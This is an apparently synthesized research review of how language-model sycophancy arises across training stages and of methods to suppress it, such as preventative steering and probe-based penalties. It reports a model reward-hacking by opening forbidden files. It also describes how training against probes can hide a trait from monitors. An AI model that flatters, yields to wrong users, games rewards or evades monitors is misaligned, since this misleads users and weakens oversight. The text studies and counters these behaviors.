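Yao and colleagues found that base models also distinguish between sources. They inserted sentences such as "I think the answer is B" before each question and varied who made the claim and how forcefully. They made ten comparisons, such as whether a professor moved the answer more than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The effect went in the same direction in the base model and the released model trained from it in 196 of 200 cases.

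Most of this influence occurs even without a claim, though. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" shifted models toward B at least half as much as the professor's statement did. In base models, a claim from the unreliable stranger added almost nothing to the effect of this mention, while a claim from the professor or the user added about one unit of log-odds. Post-training raised the latter to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

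*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows persona vectors through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 and finds that they form early and stay stable. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) reports that the traits in that study included sycophancy and that the early vectors can still steer post-trained models.

Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, including 504 from pretraining. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story, such as one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started with the same answer. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the researchers measured how much more often the model reversed its verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

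In OLMo 3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave in at its first published checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, the difference stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 10 points to 27. A base model that shows the behavior may not have learned it from ordinary text, since many developers now include examples of assistants answering users before post-training officially begins. Huang and Cai can't isolate the cause because the data, objective and amount of training change together.

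### What supervised fine-tuning adds

Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every published stage of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. In SycEval, a user argues against correct answers to math and medical questions. The second benchmark uses opinion questions from the same Anthropic collection as their steering examples, and the third, ELEPHANT, measures social sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

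| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
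| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimization raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The SFT checkpoint's score was always at least 92% of the score after preference optimization. Yang and colleagues conclude that preferences are not the main cause of sycophancy.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the contribution of preference optimization. On the opinion questions, a model that ignored the user would still agree with them about half the time. Counting only agreement above 50%, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint had reached 83% of the later level. But social sycophancy rises sharply at SFT in all three models, mostly through validation and indirectness. The base models already tended to accept the user's framing.

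Yang and colleagues also scored the training data by how strongly it activated their steering direction. The average SFT example scored about the same as the average preference example in SmolLM3, higher in Tülu 3 and lower in OLMo 3. SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

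This is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. The highest-scoring data contained many words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly detect cheerfulness. DPO also learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so that difference matters more than a preference dataset's average score. In all three families, the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones.

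SFT changes how models behave in conversation, too. Yao and colleagues let each model answer, then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that gave usable replies dropped at most 20% of their correct answers at almost every level of confidence, and nearly none of their most confident ones. The released models dropped more than half of their least confident answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones. In Tülu 3, this behavior was strongest right after SFT.

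A low rate in base models may reflect text prediction rather than resistance, since repeating an answer that already appears in the text is often a good prediction. The result still shows that post-training makes models more likely to retract answers when challenged, as GPT-4 did in the exchange about rice.

When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models changed their answers on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. For most of these models, being confident in an answer did little to prevent a change. OLMo 2 gave up every one of its firmest answers at each post-training stage. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence should give up a firm answer less often than a shaky one. Qwen2.5 Instruct did behave that way, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

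Post-training also determines which questions a model gives in on. Huang and Cai measured the effect of pressure on each question separately. They then tested whether results from earlier checkpoints helped predict the released model's pattern after accounting for the models' answers without pressure. Results from base models barely improved the prediction. For Tülu 3 8B, results from its own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while results from a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. Two models can have the same opinion heads from their shared base and still be vulnerable on different questions.

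### How optimization amplifies a slight bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how preference training could make a model more sycophantic. They consider a model that maximizes its reward while paying a penalty for moving away from its starting behavior. If *π*₀(*y*|*x*) is the starting probability of response *y* to prompt *x*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward, the best possible policy is

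*π*(*y*|*x*) = *π*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*βr*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *β* is the strength of optimization, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose that each response either agrees with a user's false claim or corrects it. Let *p* be the starting probability of agreeing, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the average of exp(*βr*) over agreeing and correcting responses. The probability of agreeing then changes by

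*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

The reward comes from raters. Under the usual model of their choices, the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to another equal the difference between the rewards of the two responses.

For example, suppose there are only two responses, and raters prefer the agreeing one 55% of the time. A bias of 5 points is realistic, since matching the user's beliefs had an effect of at most about 6 points in Sharma and colleagues' data. The agreeing response earns ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, more reward than the correction. If the model agrees 20% of the time before training, its odds of agreeing are 0.25, and training changes them to

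0.25 × (0.55/0.45)^*β*

| Optimization strength *β* | Probability of agreeing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The change formula gives the same result. At *β* = 10, setting the correction's reward to zero makes *m*₁ about 7.44, *m*₀ = 1 and *Z* = 2.29. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.44 / 2.29 = 0.45, which raises the probability from 20% to 65%.

The same mechanism would reduce agreement to about 3% if raters preferred the correction 55% of the time and *β* were 10. If the model never agreed before this training, *p* would be zero and training would not change it. This explains how training makes an existing behavior more common, but something earlier has to produce the behavior.

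The effect of strong optimization also depends more on the best-rewarded responses than on the average ones. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0, while 90% of agreeing responses have a reward of −0.5 and the other 10% have +1, so agreement has the lower average reward. With *β* = 1, training lowers the model's rate of agreement from 20% to 17%, but with *β* = 5 it raises the rate to 79%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often public reward models favor agreement with a user's false suggestion. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and reduced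 it on the others.

This is good evidence that rewards can push a model toward either agreeing with users or correcting them. It doesn't establish that preference training increases sycophancy overall, since correction had the higher reward on most prompts. The researchers also generated the scored responses by telling the model whether to agree or correct, so those responses may differ from what it would write without that instruction.

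### Preference data with no sycophancy in it

OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during training in a way that a bias toward agreement doesn't explain. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked it 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways without naming an alternative. OLMo 3 7B gave in 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final stage.

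Almost nothing in the preference data resembles this test. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of those. A judge model found that 5.9% of chosen and 6.4% of rejected responses agreed with a stance the user had taken. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. If OLMo 3 had learned its raters' preference against false claims, DPO should have made it less sycophantic.

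The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. For nearly half of the pairs, OLMo's developers took the chosen response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, without judging the responses individually. The larger model gives in to challenges 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. DPO rewards whatever makes a response more typical of the first model than of the second, so the ideal reward for a response *y* is

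ln(*p*_chosen(*y*) / *p*_rejected(*y*))

Giving in is much more typical of Qwen3-32B than of the other model, so a student that learns the general difference between the two could become more likely to give in without ever seeing an example of it.

To test this, Blank and colleagues generated new responses with different pairs of models and trained 15 students from the same SFT checkpoint. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows three of the pairs, each in both orders, with the teachers' rates in brackets.

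| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

In the OLMo 2 pair, the smaller model is the more sycophantic one, and choosing its responses made the student more sycophantic, so the effect isn't just due to learning from a more capable teacher. But the last two rows don't fit this pattern. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet choosing the 14B model's responses nearly doubled the student's rate of sycophancy. Some other difference between larger and smaller models, perhaps in how readily they follow instructions, must also contribute.

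The contrast between responses matters more than the chosen responses. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint on the chosen responses alone, the rate at which it gave in rose to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as the one from DPO. Six other methods that contrast chosen and rejected responses raised the rate to between 32% and 45%. A student trained with a contrast can also give in more often than its teacher, and the student in the first row does so almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B.

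Removing preference data suspected of causing sycophancy hardly reduced it. Blank and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the DPO and SFT checkpoints on their test, then compared it with the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. Removing the 60,000 best-matching pairs, out of about 260,000, did not reduce sycophancy. Removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had earlier cut a different unwanted behavior by 63%. Fel and colleagues repeated the filtering with a different sycophancy direction and got only a small reduction.

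Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset, but the probes may instead be failing to detect it. Either way, a dataset's score along a sycophancy direction poorly predicts whether training on that dataset makes a model sycophantic. This is another reason to doubt Yang and colleagues' ranking of datasets.

### Why the studies disagree

Yang and colleagues say preferences are not to blame for sycophancy, while Blank and colleagues trace a large increase in it to preference optimization. Both tested OLMo 3 7B, but they used different types of challenge, which can explain most of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues found that preference optimization made the model yield more to users who expressed doubt without proposing another answer, which had rarely moved it before. When they added challenges that named a wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5%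 of the time after SFT, which left little room for an increase, and 96.7% after DPO. SycEval's users also propose another answer, and argue for it, and OLMo 3 already gave in to them 60.5% of the time after SFT.

The training recipe explains another part of the disagreement. In Tülu 3, preference optimization made the model more resistant to pushback in all three checkpoint studies. In Blank and colleagues' study, the rate of yielding to pushback fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. But when they retrained the same SFT checkpoint on OLMo 3's preference data, the rate rose to 28.6%. The effect of preference optimization therefore depends on the preference data. It also depends on the kind of sycophancy, since Tülu 3's official preference stage reduced yielding to pushback but increased agreement with users' opinions.

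The studies also conflict over base models. Huang and Cai found that many give in to bare challenges, while Yao and colleagues found that they mostly don't. Huang and Cai's questions have only two possible answers, so doubting one suggests the other, and the model didn't choose the answer being challenged. Yao and colleagues looked only at questions the model had answered correctly. They found base models giving in more often on only one dataset, which had two-option questions.

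The findings are therefore more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. During pretraining, models learn to weigh claims in the prompt. SFT usually teaches them to validate users and retract answers, and preference optimization increases or reduces these behaviors depending on the data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's formula is consistent with this, because it requires the behavior to exist already. But their explanation of where the biased reward comes from doesn't fit OLMo 3, whose preference data didn't favor agreement with false claims.

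This counts against the idea that sycophancy always comes from learning to win approval. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after training on pairs that nobody had judged for quality, and its agreement with users' opinions rose most in the final stage, which mainly rewards verifiable answers. Human approval could still have had an indirect effect through the SFT data. Yang and colleagues point out that much of this data comes from frontier models that had already gone through preference training, and their developers don't publish their training recipes.

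None of these studies traced individual attention heads through every training stage. Sycophancy relies on largely different heads when a user only expresses doubt than when the user names an answer, and the response to doubt alone is the form that preference optimization increased in OLMo 3. Patching both sets of heads in OLMo 3's base, SFT and DPO checkpoints would show whether DPO strengthened the heads involved in responding to doubt, or left them unchanged and altered how later layers respond to their output.

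## Suppressing sycophancy inside the model during training and checking the result

OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during preference optimization, even though filters flagged little sycophancy in its preference data. When there is little to filter out, a developer has to change what the model learns from the data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this. The developer can train with a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, so that the model learns to associate the trait with the prompt (*inoculation prompting*). They can also add the trait's direction to the activations during training, or subtract a score for the trait from the reward.

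To test these methods, Bhalla and colleagues wrote traits such as conflict avoidance and overconfidence into 5% of the data for Llama-3.1-8B's supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. All three methods usually reduced the trait substantially. Deleting the tokens that expressed it was less reliable, because most of the traits were spread through whole responses. But the researchers had put the traits into the data themselves, so every method had clear examples to work on, whereas OLMo 3's preference data had very few.

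### Adding the unwanted direction during training

Anthropic compares preventative steering to a vaccine, because it gives the model a dose of the trait that the developer wants to avoid.

1. Extract the trait's persona vector *v* from the model before fine-tuning.
2. During fine-tuning, replace the activation *h* at one or more layers with *h* + *αv*, where *α* is positive.
3. Update the weights in the usual way.
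4. Stop adding the vector once training is over.

Training on sycophantic data pushes a model to become more sycophantic, since that helps it predict the responses. If the added vector already makes the model sycophantic, changing the weights in the same direction does little to improve its predictions.

For example, suppose the model's activation has a value of 1 along the sycophancy direction, and the model fits the training data best when this value is 5. Suppose also that the loss is the squared distance from 5, and that training can change only this value.

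| Amount added | Total at the start | Loss at the start | Model's own value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | −1 |
| 9 | 10 | 25 | −4 |

Without the vector, training raises the model's own value to 5. Adding 4 makes the model fit the data immediately, so its own value stays at 1. Adding 6 or 9 overshoots, so training pushes the model's own value below its starting point. When the developer then removes the vector, the model is less sycophantic than it was before training.

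Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found this reversal in a real model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They calculated which change in the activations would most improve the model's predictions, and compared its direction with that of the persona vector. Training on "evil" responses pushed the activations further along the "evil" vector, and adding the vector reversed the push. For the other five traits they tested, including sycophancy, steering with the matching vector also produced a push away from the trait.

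The reversal explains only part of the effect. When Grant and colleagues removed this component of the push, preventative steering still protected the model, though less well. The vaccine comparison is also incomplete. It suggests that the vector makes the training data easier to predict, but at strengths that protected the model, the vector could make the data harder to predict, as in the last row of the table.

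Strong steering can also stop a model from learning harmless traits. Grant and colleagues trained the model on evil responses written entirely in capital letters. Without steering, it scored 91.9 out of 100 for evil and wrote 99.4% of its letters as capitals. With steering, the evil score fell to 37.5, but the share of capitals also fell, to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the evil behavior but also blocked the capitals. A developer who wants a model to learn a friendly style from sycophantic examples could run into the same problem.

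Steering after training can lose more of what the model has just learned than preventative steering does. Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught the same Qwen model 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. With the steering strength chosen to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering after training. Steering after training also lowered the MMLU score more, as in Anthropic's original tests.

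Chen and Arditi also tested preventative steering on data that doesn't induce sycophancy, including ordinary medical answers and responses the model had written itself. Sycophancy fell from a low level to about zero, with almost no effect on MMLU. We would expect a drop from the example above. If the model fits the data best at its current value of 1, adding 4 makes training lower that value to −3. A developer could therefore use preventative steering without knowing whether the data is harmful. However, MMLU doesn't measure whether the model still accepts a user's valid correction, and the sycophancy score could be near zero partly because the model has become too reluctant to agree.

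Other tests have found weaker protection. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that induced sycophancy or hallucination, raising the intended trait to between 89% and 100%. The table shows how much sycophancy remained under the strongest preventative steering. It also shows how the steering changed the models' responses to harmful requests, measured by the percentage of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench and the percentage of unsafe requests the models complied with on XSTest.

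| Model | Remaining sycophancy | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2 → 11.9 | 8.5 → 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20 → 14 | Slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48 → 48 | 42 → 59 |

Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain some of the difference. Tang and colleagues also chose the layer for the 14B model by scaling up their choice for the 7B model. The changes in safety scores come from single runs and go in different directions, so it's hard to say whether steering made any of the models more or less safe. MMLU and coherence scores barely changed in any of these tests, so those scores alone would not have revealed even the large shift in the 14B model's compliance with unsafe requests.

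### Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used the internal activations of a reward model instead of those of the chatbot. A reward model reads a response in order to score it, so its activations may represent the response's sycophancy even if the score it produces doesn't penalize this. They trained a linear probe to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses, then replaced the reward *R* with

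*R* − *λS*

where *S* is the probe's score and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a flattering response has a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy score of 3, while an honest one has a reward of 1.6 and a score of −1. With *λ* = 0.5, the flattering response gets 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the honest one gets 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1, so the honest response now wins.

They chose *λ* so that, across responses to the same prompt, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward. A larger penalty could have dominated the reward, and a much smaller one would rarely have changed which response scored highest.

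To test the method, the researchers had the chatbot OpenChat-3.5 write up to 32 reviews of a poem and kept the one with the highest reward. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 then judged how often the review was more positive when the user gave an opinion than when they gave none. The measure of sycophancy was the difference between this rate for users who liked the poem and the rate for users who disliked it.

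On 300 poems, choosing from more reviews widened this gap under the original reward and narrowed it under the penalized one. The penalty can therefore select less sycophantic reviews, but the experiment doesn't show that training on the penalized reward would work, because Papadatos and Freedman never updated the chatbot's weights. They also left the trade-off with performance for future work. And because the test compares reviews of the same poem, a model that gave every poem the same excessive praise could have no gap.

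In the optimization framework of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, subtracting the penalty *λS* from the reward multiplies a response's probability by exp(−*βλS*), and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. In the earlier example, optimization with *β* = 10 raised agreement with a false claim from 20% to 65%. If the agreeing response scores 1 point higher on the probe, *λ* = 0.2 should keep agreement at about 20%, and *λ* = 0.4 should lower it to about 3%.

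But the penalty is only as specific to sycophancy as the probe is. If the probe gives the same extra point to agreement with a true claim, then with *λ* = 0.2 the penalty also divides the odds of that agreement by about 7.4. A model that would otherwise have agreed with the true claim 90% of the time would agree only 55% of the time.

The closest test of this idea in actual preference optimization found little benefit. Fel and colleagues subtracted a sycophancy score while training OLMo 3 on the pairs that had made it more sycophantic in earlier experiments. The penalty reduced sycophancy only by also reducing the model's other gains from the training, much as a lower learning rate did. Inoculation prompting had the same problem.

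The reason is probably that this training depends on the difference between two responses:

(*R*_chosen − *R*_rejected) − *λ*(*S*_chosen − *S*_rejected)

If both responses have nearly the same sycophancy score, the second term is close to zero and the penalty changes almost nothing. A judge model labeled less than 1% of the responses in OLMo 3's data as sycophantic. But Papadatos and Freedman's poem prompts encouraged the chatbot to flatter the user, so its candidate reviews varied enough in sycophancy for the penalty to have an effect.

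### Penalizing the chatbot's own activations

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes new responses, so a developer can score its own activations as it writes them. They could also have a judge model score the text. For example, they could use the reward

*r* = *c* − *J*/100 − (*p* − *μ*)/*σ*

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *J* is the judge's sycophancy score from 0 to 100, and *p* is the activation's position along a sycophancy direction. Subtracting the average *μ* and dividing by the standard deviation *σ* expresses that position in standard deviations.

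Suppose a response is correct, the judge gives it a sycophancy score of 40, and its activation is one standard deviation above average. Its reward is 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4. Removing all the sycophancy the judge can see would raise the reward by 0.4, but lowering the activation by two standard deviations would raise it by 2. Training would therefore mostly lower the activation, even if the text remained just as deferential. The two terms have very different influence despite both having a weight of 1, which is why Papadatos and Freedman set their weight by how much the scores varied.

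In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested probe penalties in medical conversations. They trained Qwen3-4B on questions in which a patient suggested a diagnosis that was right half the time. The model earned 1 point for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that matched the patient's suggestion. Always agreeing with the patient would therefore earn 0.75 points on average, which made it a good strategy for a model that was right less than about three quarters of the time on its own. The model became more sycophantic during training.

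Penalizing responses flagged by a probe did not reduce this sycophancy. Wong and colleagues then lowered the threshold for flagging a response, replaced hard questions with easier ones, and dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. With these changes, sycophancy fell by 22.4%, to about the level of a model trained without the reward for agreeing with wrong patients, while performance fell by 1.2%. Replacing the probe with a judge model that read the text reduced sycophancy by 23.2% with no loss of performance, so reading the activations had no clear advantage here.

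Several researchers have found that training a model against a probe can lower the probe's score without changing the behavior the probe was meant to detect. A lower score during training is therefore not evidence that the model is less sycophantic.

Whether the trait remains detectable may depend on how the training uses the probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two methods on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. For preference optimization, they generated five responses to each toxic comment and used a probe to pick the least toxic as the chosen response and the most toxic as the rejected one. As a control, they had a text classifier pick the pair. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss:

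loss = prediction loss + *λ* · *P*(toxic | *h*)

After training, the researchers fitted new probes on the changed models. Before training, the model wrote toxic responses to 22% or 23% of the test prompts.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |
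| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.957 |

New probes could still detect toxicity after either kind of probe-based training. After preference optimization, toxicity was easier to detect if the training had used probes rather than the text classifier. But after supervised fine-tuning, it was just as easy to detect without the penalty.

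Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference optimization encourages the model to keep the features that separate chosen from rejected responses. The evidence is limited, since they ran each method only once. They also measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, so the supervised penalty's apparent benefit amounts to three responses. A model that rarely writes anything toxic also provides few positive examples for estimating an AUROC.

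### Penalizing reliance on sycophancy

Fel and colleagues' most successful method penalizes the model for using its representation of sycophancy to decide which response to prefer, but not for having that representation. They compare this to a résumé-screening program, which might detect an applicant's gender but shouldn't let it affect the score.

To find a direction, they collected 4,706 conversations in which OLMo 3's supervised checkpoint answered a question correctly and the user then challenged it. They computed a difference-in-means direction from second replies that abandoned the right answer and ones that kept it. During preference optimization, they penalized reliance on this direction at layer 17. Let *m* be the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favors the chosen response over the rejected one, and let *v* be the direction scaled to length 1. Reliance is

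*q* = (rate at which *m* changes along *v*) × (*v·h*)

and the training minimizes

preference loss + *λq*²

For example, suppose the activation's value along the sycophancy direction is 2, and increasing it by one unit raises the margin by 0.3. Then *q* = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and with *λ* = 0.3 the penalty is 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.108. If the margin stopped depending on the direction, the penalty would fall to zero even if the activation's value stayed at 2.

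Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction every ten steps because training changes the model's representations. They trained on nearly 125,000 of the pairs that contrast Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B. This was a hard test because Blank and colleagues had found that training on only this kind of pair made OLMo 3 more sycophantic than training on its full preference dataset.

The penalty prevented the rise in sycophancy, and the 7B model's average score on six benchmarks still improved about as much as it did with ordinary training. Preventative steering with the same direction had moderate success. The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, though the 32B result is less certain because ordinary training had increased that model's sycophancy less.

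This penalty probably succeeded where subtracting a score failed because it doesn't need sycophantic examples in the preference data. Subtracting a score can only change which responses the training favors, and few of the responses in the data were sycophantic. The reliance penalty changes how the model's weights adapt to the same responses. But penalties that measured reliance in other ways, such as by replacing the activation's value along the direction with the value from another example, did not work for sycophancy.

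The change was concentrated in a small part of the model. Fel and colleagues took five consecutive layers from the model trained with the penalty and put them into the model trained without it. The best sets of five ended at layer 17 or just after it. They recovered up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and kept the benchmark average within 0.6 points. Swapping in any single layer after the penalized one had no effect. Comparing the two models' attention heads in those five layers could show whether the penalty weakened the heads that respond to a user's doubt.

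### Checking the trained model

A developer needs different tests to find out whether training changed the behavior, whether the change extends to other kinds of sycophancy, and whether the model can still be monitored.

#### Fresh probes

Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring, each of which changes more of the original probe than the level before.

1. Reuse the original probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
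3. Fit a nonlinear probe at that layer.
4. Read a different layer.
5. Have a different model read the input or output.

If the first check fails and the second succeeds, the trained model still contains the information and the developer only needs a new probe. The fifth check can detect sycophancy in the text, but not what information remains inside the model.

In the sycophancy experiment, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during training, while a new linear probe stayed at 1.0. That perfect score was easy to reach because the researchers wrote the test replies from ten templates, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" and "I stand by my answer". Even with the answer letter excluded, a text classifier could separate the two kinds of reply perfectly. A harder test would be to predict whether the model will give in from its activations before it replies.

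Refitted probes also worked when Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B not to cheat at an arithmetic game. When the training could change the activations directly through the probe's score, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, but a refitted probe reached at least 0.97. In the versions that used the score only as a reward, the original probe's accuracy stayed at 0.87 to 0.90.

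A probe can still detect sycophancy after successful training, because a model can represent sycophancy without acting on it. If every new probe fails, the trait may have disappeared from the probed layer, or the model may represent it in a form those probes can't detect. Only behavioral tests can show whether the model has become less sycophantic.

#### Held-out forms of sycophancy

Fel and colleagues measured sycophancy by challenging answers to multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show whether the trained model would still praise bad poems, validate a user who was in the wrong, or adopt a user's political opinions. The type of pushback also matters, because OLMo 3 gave in almost every time a user named a wrong answer, even before preference optimization began. Preventing an increase during that stage would therefore leave a lot of sycophancy in place.

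Training against an internal direction can change behavior on tasks outside the training. In the arithmetic game, Qwen could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target number. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the game, it also opened a forbidden file containing the solution in 99% of chess puzzles, up from 30% before training. Models trained with a penalty based on internal activations opened the file in at most 0.4% of puzzles, although none had trained on chess.

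The corresponding experiment for sycophancy would penalize a model for giving in to users on factual questions, then measure whether its praise and emotional validation also fell. If they did, that would be evidence that all three behaviors depend on something in common, perhaps an estimate of what the user would approve of. If only the factual sycophancy fell, the behaviors would more likely be separate habits. The second result seems more probable, because the directions for praise and agreement are nearly perpendicular and pruning weights for factual sycophancy did not reliably reduce the other forms.

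#### Genuine agreement and useful corrections

Fel and colleagues computed their direction from conversations that all began with a right answer, so giving in was always a mistake. The direction could therefore represent giving in to any challenge, including a justified one. To check for this, a developer should measure how often the model agrees with users who state something true, and how often it accepts a correction when its first answer was wrong.

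Suppose a model first answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The user then suggests a wrong answer to each of those 60 questions and the right answer to each of the other 40.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 18 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Corrections accepted | 32 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Final answers correct | 74 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

An ordinary sycophancy test would include only the first row and show an improvement from 30% to 10%. But the model has become less useful because it now rejects most valid corrections.

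The right balance depends on how often users are right, so studies should report the two rates separately as well as in a combined score. They should also test how models respond to reliable sources, since instructions to resist users can make a model resist textbooks too. Wong and colleagues' experiment with medical questions comes closer to this standard than most training experiments, because half of the patients' suggestions were correct and the performance score rewarded the model for accepting them. Fel and colleagues counted any changed answer as sycophantic, so a model that rejected every correction would have received a perfect score.
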